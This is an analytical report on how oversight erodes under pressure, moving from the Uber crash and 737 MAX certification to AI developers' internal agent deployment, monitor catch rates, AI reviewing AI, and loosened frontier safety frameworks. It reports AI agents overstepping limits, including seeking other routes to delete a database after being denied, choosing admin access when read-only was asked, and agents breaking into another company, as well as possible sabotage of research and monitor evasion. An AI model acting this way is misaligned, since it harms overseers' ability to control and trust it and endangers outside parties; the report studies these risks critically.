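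The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and called it typical of automation complacency, which means monitoring an automated system too little. She failed to look, which differs from automation bias, where a person accepts a machine's bad advice. Watching television at work was against the rules, but a company that asks hundreds of people to watch a mostly reliable machine for hours should expect some of them to stop watching. The NTSB accordingly listed Uber's poor supervision of operators and its lack of measures against complacency among the contributing causes.

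### The certification of the 737 MAX

Two new Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing all 346 people on board. In both, a faulty sensor activated MCAS, software that automatically pushes the aircraft's nose down in certain conditions. *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), written by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, examines how the aircraft passed its safety checks.

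The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets some Boeing employees check, on its behalf, that designs meet its rules. These employees have to protect the public from mistakes by the company that pays them. The FAA delegated this work before the MAX, but the committee's staff conclude that it had come to delegate so much that its own ability to oversee Boeing had eroded. Meanwhile, Boeing was under great financial pressure to compete with Airbus's A320neo, and worked hard to cut costs and keep the MAX on schedule.

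In 2013, one of these employees agreed with a plan to present MCAS as part of an existing system, which would avoid stricter certification requirements and extra pilot training. Boeing also did not classify MCAS as safety-critical, and it let the system act on data from a single sensor, on the grounds that pilots could handle a malfunction. Federal guidelines assumed pilots would respond within four seconds, but a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic".

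Boeing didn't share that test with the FAA or its customers, and the rules didn't require it to. In 2016, a Boeing employee acting for the FAA raised concerns inside the company about faulty sensor readings and repeated activation of MCAS, which later contributed to both crashes, but did not pass those concerns on to the FAA. Boeing saved time and money while the airlines' passengers and crews bore the risk.

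Boeing and the FAA have suggested that the certification complied with the regulations. If so, the regulations were inadequate, as the House Committee argues. Other critics blame the airlines' pilots and mechanics. The day before the first crash, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, but with help from a third pilot, who was travelling in the cockpit and recognised what was happening. The captain didn't mention in the maintenance log the switches they had used to stop it, so the next crew didn't know about them.

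### Competition and safer flying

Competition doesn't always make an industry less safe. Aircraft makers and airlines compete hard, yet large US passenger airlines had no crash that killed more than one person between February 2009 and January 2025. Two crashes of a new model within five months stood out partly because flying had become so safe.

Safety specialists give some of the credit to the industry's institutions. The NTSB investigates accidents to find their causes rather than assign blame, and nobody can use its reports as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. It also publishes its findings, so airlines can learn from each other's crashes. Aviation companies use safety management systems, which require them to assess risks, keep checking that protections work, and train staff to report problems. The NTSB judged Uber's test programme by this standard and found serious gaps. Uber then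 hired a manager from aviation safety and expected a full system to take four to five years to build.

Regulators can also ground an aircraft. The FAA grounded the MAX three days after the second crash, by which time China, the European Union and Canada had already done so. The plane was still grounded 18 months later. Manufacturers therefore have a strong financial reason to avoid accidents, much like the firms in Tsoy's model that compete to prevent failures their customers can see.

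It is hard to say how much these institutions achieved, because aircraft, weather forecasting and pilot training also improved. The Boeing 737 MAX also passed through the same system. Aviation shows that an industry can become safer while its companies compete, but a good industry-wide record doesn't prove that every company's checks still work.

### What accident reports can't count

Investigators study organisations that had accidents, so they can't tell how often relaxed oversight leads to one. Suppose 500 organisations relax their checks and 500 don't, and 10 of the first group have an accident, compared with one of the second. An investigator would find relaxed checks behind 10 of the 11 accidents, although 98% of the organisations that relaxed them had no accident.

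In that example, relaxing checks makes an accident ten times as likely. If instead 900 of the organisations had relaxed their checks and every organisation had the same 1% chance of an accident, investigators would expect to find relaxed checks in nine out of ten accidents, even though relaxing them made no difference to the risk. The accident files would look nearly the same in both cases. If Rasmussen is right that almost every organisation drifts, then finding drift in accident files alone is weak evidence that it caused the accidents.

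Investigators also judge events in hindsight. Vaughan points out that O-ring damage and loose foam seemed like clear danger signals only after the accidents. Investigators can disagree about causes, too. The Challenger commission mostly blamed managers' decisions and poor communication, while the Columbia board blamed NASA's whole organisation and found that the same causes lay behind both disasters. The board's finding isn't fully independent support for Vaughan's theory, because she worked on its staff.

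These problems affect some findings less. Volvo's simulations compared the same crash with and without emergency braking, and the slow response by Boeing's test pilot came before anyone had died. Such evidence can show that a particular protection mattered, but not how often companies remove such protections safely.

### From aircraft and cars to AI agents

People already apply Vaughan's idea to AI. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a senior security engineer at Amazon, compares people who approve agents' actions to nurses who hear constant false alarms. He expects the approvers to start well but "pretty quickly" do a poor job. This is his opinion rather than a measurement, but it fits the decline Anthropic found among its paid testers.

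The moving standard probably applies best to AI oversight. A programmer who has allowed an agent to run one family of commands is likely to judge the next request against that permission rather than against their original caution. Dependence on information from the people or systems under review also applies. Many programmers rely on an agent's own account of what it did, much as NASA's senior officials relied on the project's engineers. AI developers also run many of the safety tests on their own models, which gives them a conflict of interest like that of Boeing's employees.

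Other features of these cases may not carry over to AI agents. NASA took nearly five years to fly 24 times, whereas a busy agent can complete 24 tasks in a morning. People could therefore come to trust an agent much faster, leaving less time for anyone to notice and intervene. An agent's mistakes may also be less obvious than a crash, so an error such as corrupting a set of scientific results may not be investigated.

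An AI agent can also look for a way around a restriction, which an O-ring can't. Brandwine describes agents that decide to delete a database as part of an upgrade and, when told they lack permission, look for another way to do it. He also notes that agents, unlike people, don't fear losing their jobs or going to prison. A rule that would deter an employee may therefore do little to stop an agent, so people who remove a technical barrier shouldn't assume that an instruction will work in its place.

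Companies that oversee AI agents can test their reviewers with planted problems more easily than NASA or Uber could, and can have the results within seconds. NASA could not launch a crewed shuttle with a deliberately damaged seal to see whether its reviewers would object.

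## Developers' reports on using AI in their own research

AI developers use their own agents heavily, including some models that are not available to anyone else. Internal deployment is a developer's use of its own models inside the company, often before or without public release. The pressures described so far also apply to internal deployment, and some of its features make them stronger.

The people who decide how closely to supervise an internal agent also benefit from its speed. A research team that waits for a reviewer delays its own project, while much of the harm from a badly supervised model may affect people outside the company. In July 2026, for example, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company, Hugging Face. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, compares the break-in to a new aircraft crashing onto bystanders during a test flight in Transformer's *Internal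 AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*.

Outsiders can't easily see what is happening, which also makes it harder for rivals to enforce a slowdown. Someone who looked only at Anthropic's public models could argue that its progress had not sped up apart from one jump, according to thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The faster trend becomes clear only with unreleased models included. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build their own successors.)

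Staff may also stop understanding what they approve. In Anthropic's June 2026 article *When AI builds itself*, one employee said they had not written any code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic chose these comments, so they don't show how common the problem is.

Researchers also ask each other for help less often. Several OpenAI teams used to hold sessions where colleagues could get help with failing experiments. Attendance fell in 2026, and one team stopped holding them, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). Asking for less help probably saves everyone time, but a colleague who helps fix an experiment also sees what it is doing and may notice something wrong.

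### How much of the work AI does

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, up from a few percent before February 2025. Anthropic counts the lines merged into production that it can attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's work and software generated some of the remaining lines automatically.

Other estimates of how much of Anthropic's code AI writes differ because people count different things. The company's leaders have said 90% or more, including scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* examined an earlier claim of 90% by the chief executive, Dario Amodei. It estimated that the claim held for merged code only on a minority of teams, and that the company average was closer to 50%. In January, one engineer said that AI wrote all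 of his code, while a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company-wide figure was 70% to 90%.

The amount of code merged is more informative than these percentages, which don't show how much of the code anyone checked. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. But if engineers spent as many hours on review as before, each line would get an eighth as much time.

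Anthropic also estimates that Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development work in August 2026, up from under 1% in February. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company uses a scale from the research group Epoch AI, which runs from 0 (no AI involvement) to 5 (no human involvement). At level 3, AI "collaborates", doing large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it "leads", completing most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Claude had not reached level 5 in any area that Anthropic measured.

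Levels 3 and 4 differ partly in how closely a person directs the work, so the rise to 26% also reflects less supervision. The scale doesn't measure the quality of the remaining supervision, so even approval without real review could count as supervision.

In September, OpenAI said that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, someone intervened at least once. OpenAI says that agents need more steering as tasks become more complex, so tasks that would take a person days presumably needed more.

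| Company | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Share of merged lines of code attributed to Claude | Over 80% (May 2026) |
| Anthropic | Share of research and development work that Claude "leads" | Under 1% (February 2026), 26% (August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Agents' total running time for each human workday, in eight-hour days | 3.1 (mid-August 2026) |
| OpenAI | Share of successful four-to-eight-hour tasks with human intervention | Over half (six months to July 2026) |

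The companies measured different things, so the table can't show which has automated more of its research. But OpenAI's running time shows how limited supervision has to be. Its agents do 3.1 days of work for every human workday, so researchers who did nothing except watch their agents could spend about 19 minutes on each hour of agent work.

### Supervising agents inside the company

Anthropic relies mainly on automated checks. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform. A monitor examined every action before it took effect and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions that month. A separate system looked for problems afterwards. According to Mint, it flagged about 100,000 transcripts (records of what agents did) each week for further automated review and passed about 50 of the most serious cases to people.

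Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* adds that the later system flagged one or two transcripts in every 1,000. If so, it was processing 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, and people saw about one in every one to two million. So little human review could be reasonable if the automated systems reliably find the dangerous cases. Anthropic's safety depends heavily on how many of those cases the systems miss, which the block rate doesn't measure.

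Cursor's block rate of about 4% is nearly 1,900 times Anthropic's. The two companies' agents do different work and their classifiers may have different thresholds, so the gap doesn't necessarily mean that Anthropic's monitor is too lenient.

If one decision in 100,000 were seriously harmful, a billion decisions would include 10,000 harmful ones. A monitor that caught 89% of them, as Anthropic's classifier did in the study with paid testers, would miss 1,100. People reviewing 50 cases a week would see only about 220 in the same month, so even if every case they reviewed was one of those 1,100, they would miss about 880. The actual rate of harmful decisions could be much lower. The catch rate could also be lower, because the commands in that study were clearly dangerous.

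For individual programmers at Anthropic, automated permission checking is also the default. Anthropic says that all its internal use of Claude Code starts in auto mode, and describes three harmful actions that the classifier stopped:

- After an upload to an internal drive failed, Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site.
- In a long session, it tried to shut down processes across about 2,000 pods (units that run software on a cluster) and had queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of GPUs.
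- When someone asked it to set up read-only access to billing information, it chose a role with full administrative control.

These cases show that Anthropic's agents make serious mistakes and that the classifier can stop some of them. However, Anthropic selected three successes and doesn't say how many harmful actions the classifier missed. All three mistakes would have hurt Anthropic itself, so it had a strong reason to prevent them.

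Apollo Research, an outside AI safety company, tested the classifier by adding artificial attacks to records of coding sessions. The classifier missed 12% of them at first and 7% after Anthropic improved it. Anthropic had seen some of the attacks before the second test, but the classifier also improved on previously unseen attacks. Anthropic says the attacks were more malicious than anything Claude would do unprompted, so neither figure is the miss rate in ordinary use.

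In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that internal agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge. This is a judgement about what could happen, but it suggests that developers need monitoring that works on agents that try to evade it as well as on agents that make honest mistakes.

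### When models check models

An automated Claude reviewer now reads every proposed change to Anthropic's code before it can be merged. Anthropic tested the reviewer on bugs that had passed the original checks and caused past incidents on its chatbot site, and found that it would have caught about a third of them.

But Anthropic credits its engineers with writing that code, so the test mostly shows how well Claude finds human mistakes. Claude now writes most of the code, and a model reviewing work by a similar model may have the same blind spots. If both learned the same wrong idea about how a piece of software works, one will write the bug and the other will miss it. Anthropic's article doesn't give a catch rate for bugs that Claude wrote.

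Shared blind spots also make extra reviewers less valuable. Suppose two automated reviewers each miss 10% of bugs. Only 1% of bugs get past both if their misses are unrelated, but 10% do if they miss the same bugs. A company that assumed the misses were unrelated would underestimate its risk by a factor of ten in the second case, and could stop human review too early.

The consequences could be worse if a model were working against its developers. Transformer describes how a model could do this subtly, by altering experimental code, hiding inconvenient results or steering researchers towards dead ends. If the problem came from training that the reviewing model shared, the reviewer might ignore the sabotage or even help with it. Using a different company's model as a reviewer could reduce this risk but not remove it. Human reviewers also have blind spots, but theirs are less likely to match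 the model's.

Developers also use their models to measure how well those models work. Anthropic reports that Claude's success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. A session counts as a success if a Claude model judges that the agent clearly succeeded without needing corrections. The measured rate can therefore rise when people supervise the agent less closely, even if its performance hasn't improved.

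Suppose the agent makes a mistake in 40 of 100 sessions and the engineer corrects 30 of them. Corrected sessions don't count as successes, so at most 70 can. If the engineer becomes less attentive and corrects only 10, up to 90 can count, provided the judge misses the uncorrected mistakes. A rise of 50 points probably reflects a lot of real improvement, but the measure can't distinguish improvement from a decline in attention. OpenAI, which used an AI classifier to judge success, would face the same problem if it treated fewer interventions as progress.

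Anthropic checked one of its automated judges for bias. It asked models for a better next step at 129 moments when a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. A separate Claude, which was given the session's outcome, preferred the best model's suggestion 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. The judge therefore doesn't simply favour models, though it might still share their mistakes. Anthropic also used its own models as raters for the figures on work that Claude leads, and Business Today reports that the company acknowledges the risk of using AI to evaluate AI-generated work.

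### Faster research and the cost of review

Better models can speed up research, so each hour of human review delays more work. Suppose a research cycle takes nine days of work and one day of human review. Skipping the review would shorten the cycle by 10%. If AI then makes the work nine times as fast, the cycle takes one day of work and one day of review, so skipping the review would double the pace of research. The reviewer still catches just as much, but each day of review now delays what used to be nine days of work.

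If faster research produces better models, those models speed up the next cycle of research. The total speedup depends on how strong this feedback is. Suppose AI directly raises the pace of research by 20%, and each gain leads to another half as large. The gains are then 20%, 10%, 5% and so on, which add up to 40%. If each gain led to another at least as large, the pace would keep rising until something else limited it, such as a shortage of computing power.

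The best evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI development comes from METR, which studied Anthropic's internal data from August to October 2026. It found that benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR attributed about 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with a lot of uncertainty. For example, if the pace had doubled, that share would mean AI alone had raised it to about 1.8 times the old rate.

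This is fairly good evidence that AI speeds up Anthropic's research, but weak evidence that the speed-up leads to further speed-ups. Anthropic had earlier published estimates of at least 1.5 and then about 1.7. METR's figure is higher than 1.7 because it included newer, unreleased models, so the sequence doesn't show how much faster research became between the estimates. A single acceleration over a year could come from strong feedback or from a one-time improvement in tools.

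METR also warned that the index uses tasks that are easy to verify, which could exaggerate the gain, and that progress before the acceleration may have been unusually slow. But its estimate could be too low for the future if AI takes over more research tasks. METR saw no major obstacle to continued progress in the next 12 months, but had little confidence in that conclusion.

Individual workers' estimates are much higher. In informal polls, Anthropic employees said that the latest internal model made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR considered this very weak evidence, because people answered with little thought and one person's gain is not the same as the company's. The higher and lower estimates could both be correct. If AI made about half of the work in a research cycle 12 times as fast and left the rest unchanged, the whole cycle would be only about 1.8 times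 as fast, because the unchanged work would then take up more than nine tenths of the time.

That part would probably include human review, waiting for experiments to run, and deciding what to do next. Anthropic says human code review has already become a bottleneck. But if researchers are mainly waiting for computing power, a day of review may not delay the work, since a colleague can check the experiment while it waits in the queue. The pressure to cut review therefore depends on what is slowing the work down. OpenAI says computing power already limits its progress and may become a bigger constraint as other limits ease.

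AI has sped up some parts of research far more than others. Anthropic asks each new model to do the same task, which is to speed up the code that trains a small AI model. The average speed-up rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speed-up. A computer can check the result, so a human reviewer has little to do.

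Open-ended research is harder to hand over to AI. In April, Anthropic asked Claude agents to find a way for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. In a week, two researchers had closed about 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible result. The agents closed 97%, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing power. However, people chose the problem and wrote the scoring rules, and the method didn't transfer cleanly to full-scale models, a limitation the score didn't show.

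Anthropic's researchers told METR that AI mainly helps people do their research and makes few fully autonomous contributions. METR saw signs that this could soon change. For now, people choose the problems and interpret the results, so the pace of research depends partly on how fast they can think. This gives developers a reason to protect the time people spend on judgement, but also to save time by checking less.

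When oversight made one of its models harder to use, OpenAI used other models more. On 7 August, it restricted its Astra model after early evidence that the model might have dangerous cyber capabilities. In the following week, the computing power used for reinforcement learning with Astra-class models fell by 59.2%, while the amount used with other models rose by 17.2%. According to OpenAI, this increase made up for about 85% of the fall, which implies that total use fell by only about 2%.

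The restriction still reduced work on the model that worried OpenAI, which was its purpose. It also shows that a developer will accept some delay for safety. But if the other models had weaker safeguards, some research would have ended up with less oversight. OpenAI doesn't say how closely people supervised the replacement work, so the figures can't show whether overall oversight improved.

### What an outside evaluator would need to see

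Developers have an interest in appearing productive and safe, and outside reviewers have disagreed with how developers interpret their own evidence. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that one of its models posed little risk from automated research because the model couldn't easily replace junior researchers. In a May review, METR (2026) found that the company had not adequately supported this conclusion. A staff survey provided little evidence because of its small sample and the way its questions were framed. Anthropic had also overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research long before it could replace anyone.

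In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's view that Anthropic's public report "overall understates the level of acceleration". Understating the pace makes existing oversight seem adequate for longer.

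The public can't fully check METR's work either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes the assessment harder to verify, but argues that publishing the causes of the speed-up would help others go faster (ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). That is a legitimate concern, though the secrecy also protects Anthropic's commercial advantage. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but it depends on companies for access to their models.

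Even a complete account of research speed would not show how well people supervise the agents. To judge that, an evaluator would need records of who reviewed each change, how long the review took and whether the change later failed. These records should separate code written by people from code written by Claude, so that the evaluator can check whether the automated reviewer is worse at finding the kinds of mistakes it makes itself. The evaluator would also need to know when the company changed a monitor's threshold, who approved the change and what evidence they had.

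Reading a random sample of transcripts wouldn't be enough. Suppose an evaluator read 3,000 that the monitors had passed and found nothing harmful. By the 3/n rule, up to one in 1,000 passed transcripts could still be harmful, or 50,000 to 100,000 a week at the volume implied above. The evaluator would therefore also need to run seeded tests on the monitors and the people who receive the flagged cases, without revealing which cases were tests.

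A plan in Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* could make much of this possible. The company intends to bring in evaluators from several organisations, with access similar to that of its internal risk teams, to verify safety practices and report incidents. If Anthropic kept the right to redact their findings, the evaluators could still press for changes inside the company, but the public would have to take their conclusions largely on trust.

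## Changes to developers' safety rules and testing

AI companies make most of their decisions about oversight in private, but since 2023 they have published some of their rules. A frontier safety framework is a developer's own account of which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what protections it will add if it finds them. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and 11 other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI. Companies can rewrite these frameworks whenever they like, but each revision has a date and usually a stated reason, so outsiders can check whether a company that weakened a rule offered evidence that this was safe.

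### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's early rules took the form "if a model can do this, we must do that". For example, if a model could significantly help someone with basic scientific training make a biological weapon, Anthropic had to apply a stricter set of safeguards, known as ASL-3. In version 2.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), Anthropic described this as a public commitment not to train or deploy models that could cause a catastrophe unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. The company also had to show that each model was well below the danger threshold or treat the model as having crossed it.

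Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the commitment. It separates what the company will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Protection against governments stealing a model is now in the second group, so Anthropic no longer promises to provide it alone.

The company still promises to delay a "highly capable" model in two situations. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to having one, can make a strong safety argument, it will wait until it can do at least as well as they do.

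Neither promise applies if several companies are close together and one of them is careless, or if Anthropic can't tell what its rivals are doing. The old rule required more caution when there was doubt about a model, whereas doubt about rivals now frees Anthropic from its duty to delay. Anthropic must still publish its reasons for going ahead. If those reasons depend heavily on the risk that other companies already create, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an external body, must both approve.

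Anthropic (2026) justified the change by arguing that if it stopped while others continued, the least careful developers would set the pace. It also said that its capability thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous, that governments had acted slowly, and that one company might not be able to build the strongest safeguards alone. RAND, a research institute, considers meeting its own highest standard for protecting models "currently not possible".

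These reasons made the old promise hard to keep, but they are not evidence that the models had become safer. The evidence on biological weapons had become less reassuring. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low. It had supported a long laboratory trial to learn more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models become available before such studies finish. Anthropic also acknowledged that it had not yet faced the situation it feared, in which it paused while careless rivals continued.

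However, Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic kept all its existing safeguards. Version 3.0 removed a limit that applied to future decisions and was not protecting anyone at the time. Oversight would weaken in practice if Anthropic released a model that the old rule would have held back.

### A threshold that was close to taking effect

Version 3.0 also removed a rule that might soon have applied. Under version 2.2, if a model could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic, the company had to explain how it had reduced the risk of the model pursuing harmful goals of its own. On 10 February 2026, two weeks before dropping this threshold, Anthropic (2026) decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and depended on more subjective judgements than it would like.

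Anthropic had not avoided the work of reporting on risk, though the timing looks bad. It had already promised a sabotage risk report for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, and version 3.0 requires regular Risk Reports on its models. However, Anthropic no longer has to show that the risk is acceptable once a model reaches that level.

The remaining threshold for automated research is much higher. A model crosses it by compressing two years of AI progress into one, measured at the average pace from 2018 to 2024. In version 2.2, Anthropic estimated that pace from three sources of growth: computing power (4.2 times a year), better algorithms (2.8 times) and improvements after training (3 times). Multiplied together, they give about 35 times a year. Two years of progress in one would be 35², or 1,225 times, which Anthropic rounds to 1,000.

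In July 2026, Anthropic narrowed the definition further in version 3.4 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. A model doesn't cross the threshold if AI is speeding up research dramatically but other factors are slowing it down by as much. For example, if progress would have fallen to half its usual pace without AI, and AI doubles it, the overall pace is unchanged and the model stays below the threshold. Anthropic argues that a steady trend may well continue, and says it wants to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. The definition makes sense for measuring how fast AI is advancing, but it is less useful for judging whether people can still supervise the research, since AI would be doing a great deal of work that somebody should check.

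### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In April 2025, OpenAI added a provision to its safety framework that lets it "adjust" its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

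OpenAI offered no evidence that weaker safeguards would be safe, but it had not yet weakened any under this provision and promised to assess their safety before doing so. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the provision and named Max Tegmark as a critic. Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with threats from advanced AI.

The same revision ended a requirement to test for persuasion. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three areas of capability that could cause severe harm, and no longer includes persuasion. Fortune reported criticism that this made testing for disinformation voluntary. OpenAI said it would rely on its terms of service and on monitoring how people used its models. Unlike a test before release, monitoring may find misuse only after people have seen the disinformation.

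Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its February 2025 version, also has a provision about rivals. It presents its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, because they protect society only if all the relevant companies adopt them, and says that Google DeepMind's own adoption may depend on whether others do the same. A year later, Anthropic made a similar distinction between recommendations for the industry and its own commitments.

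### Days instead of months

Companies can also cut testing without changing their published rules. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers days to examine new models, compared with six months for GPT-4. OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. According to The Decoder, OpenAI published its revised framework, which combines automated tests with more detailed reviews, shortly after these reports.

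Shorter testing can be as effective as longer testing if automation speeds up the search enough. Suppose testers have a 10% chance of finding a particular flaw each week. They would find it 10% of the time in one week and 94% of the time in 26 weeks. If automation let them do 26 weeks of searching in one week, they would still find the flaw 94% of the time. If it only doubled their speed, they would find it 19% of the time in that week.

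Automation also helps find some flaws more than others. A computer can try thousands of prompts overnight, but an expert may need weeks to work out what an attacker could do with the answers. OpenAI could test its claim by running its short process on an older model that had months of testing, then counting how many of the same problems it finds. Without such a comparison, the shorter schedule doesn't show that OpenAI kept the same level of protection.

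In October 2024, Anthropic lengthened the maximum interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter deadline had forced its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Better tests may justify a longer interval, but a model can improve a lot in three extra months. Anthropic still required new tests if a model's effective compute, a measure of its training and efficiency, had grown fourfold.

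### Looser and tighter rules

The table lists these changes along with some that made rules stricter. The last column shows whether a developer that loosened a rule offered new evidence that the risk was acceptable.

| Date and developer | Before | After | Stated reason | New evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024, Anthropic (looser) | Full testing at least every three months | At least every six months | The deadline led to rushed tests | None about the models' risk |
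| April 2025, OpenAI (looser) | No published exception for rivals | Requirements may change if a rival lacks safeguards | The risks may change | None yet, but required before use |
| May 2025, Anthropic (looser) | ASL-3 security excluded only a narrow group of insiders | It excludes all sophisticated insiders | Few employees could steal a model | An argument, but no test results |
| February 2026, Anthropic (looser) | Pause if safeguards are inadequate | Delay only in certain situations involving rivals | Stopping alone may make the world less safe | None |
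| February 2026, Anthropic (tighter) | No regular report on overall risk | A Risk Report every three to six months | To make its reasoning public | Not applicable |
| April 2026, Anthropic (tighter) | Outside review required only in narrow circumstances | The trust can also request one, and approves the reviewers | None given in its summary | Not applicable |
| July 2026, Anthropic (looser) | All staff with regular clearance see unredacted Risk Reports | At least 200 employees do | Growth and sensitive information | None |
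| July 2026, Anthropic (tighter) | No duty to disclose every redaction | Anthropic must disclose each one | Its previous report already did so | Not applicable |

The May 2025 change has a wider effect than it first appears, because Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has continuing access to the systems that process a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) or can request temporary access. These people are in the best position to steal the model. Anthropic made the change in the month it first applied ASL-3 to a model. It argued that the main danger at this level was misuse by large numbers of people rather than theft by a few employees.

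Developers do add restrictions when they see new evidence of danger. OpenAI, for example, tightened its rules after the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and restricted Astra because of its possible cyber capabilities.

A promise to pause matters more than a promise to disclose redactions, so counting the changes wouldn't show whether the rules are getting stricter or looser overall. Most of Anthropic's stricter rules give people more information about its decisions, while most of its looser ones give the company more freedom to act. More information can help critics persuade a company to stop, but it doesn't require the company to do so.

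### Should safety rules depend on rivals?

Futurism reported that Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that "it wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models". The company argues that if it fell behind, it could no longer do useful safety research, and less careful developers would lead the industry.

This argument depends on three assumptions. The first is that rivals wouldn't slow down too. The second is that Anthropic's work reduces danger by more than its models add to it. Every developer can believe this about itself, even though they can't all be more careful than the others. The third is that a pause would have little effect on anyone else. Williams and Freund disagree, arguing that a company that gave up revenue because of a danger would send a credible warning and might prompt others to act. Even if no rival stopped, restraint by one company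 could help, as it does in Gan's model.

Critics reply that a safety rule matters most when it is hard to follow. If the rule lapses as soon as a careless rival catches up, it offers no protection when people most need it. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi criticises Anthropic for abandoning a commitment not to proceed when it would be dangerous, and asks whether the company broke its promises.

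The critics, too, must assume that Anthropic would have kept its promise under pressure, which Williams and Freund already thought unlikely, and that a pause would prevent more harm than it allowed. A pause could leave everyone less safe if a careless company took over Anthropic's customers and researchers.

The old promise always had exceptions. The first version of Anthropic's policy allowed it to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer likely to cause an imminent global catastrophe. The second version widened this exception to cover any competitor that was about to cross a threshold without equivalent safeguards and posed a serious risk to the world. In version 2.2, the exception appeared in a footnote. As Williams and Freund explain, Anthropic used to start from strong safeguards and could lower them if rivals had weaker ones. Now it starts from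 weaker safeguards and promises to strengthen them only if rivals do or if it has a clear lead, a difference that matters most when nobody knows what the rivals are doing.

A rival's carelessness can make a company's own safeguards less valuable against some dangers but not others. If a rival releases a model that will explain how to make a biological weapon, attackers whom Anthropic turns away can use that model instead, so Anthropic's refusals achieve less. But a company still needs safeguards to stop its own agents from sabotaging its research or escaping its control, because a rival's carelessness doesn't make those agents any safer.

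For example, suppose a rival runs a 20% risk of causing a disaster through its own agents, and a careful company runs an independent 1% risk. If the careful company relaxes its supervision and its risk rises to 5%, the chance of at least one disaster rises from 20.8% to 24%. That increase of 3.2 percentage points is nearly as large as the 4 points it would be if the rival didn't exist. A rival's behaviour is therefore a much better excuse for relaxing some protections against misuse than for supervising internal agents less closely. Anthropic's 2025 exception covered both, because it applied to every threshold, including those for automated research.

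The same distinction applies to OpenAI's provision, which allows an adjustment only if it does not meaningfully increase overall risk. If OpenAI took this condition seriously, it could hardly ever use a rival's carelessness to justify weaker supervision of its own agents, but OpenAI decides what counts as a meaningful increase.

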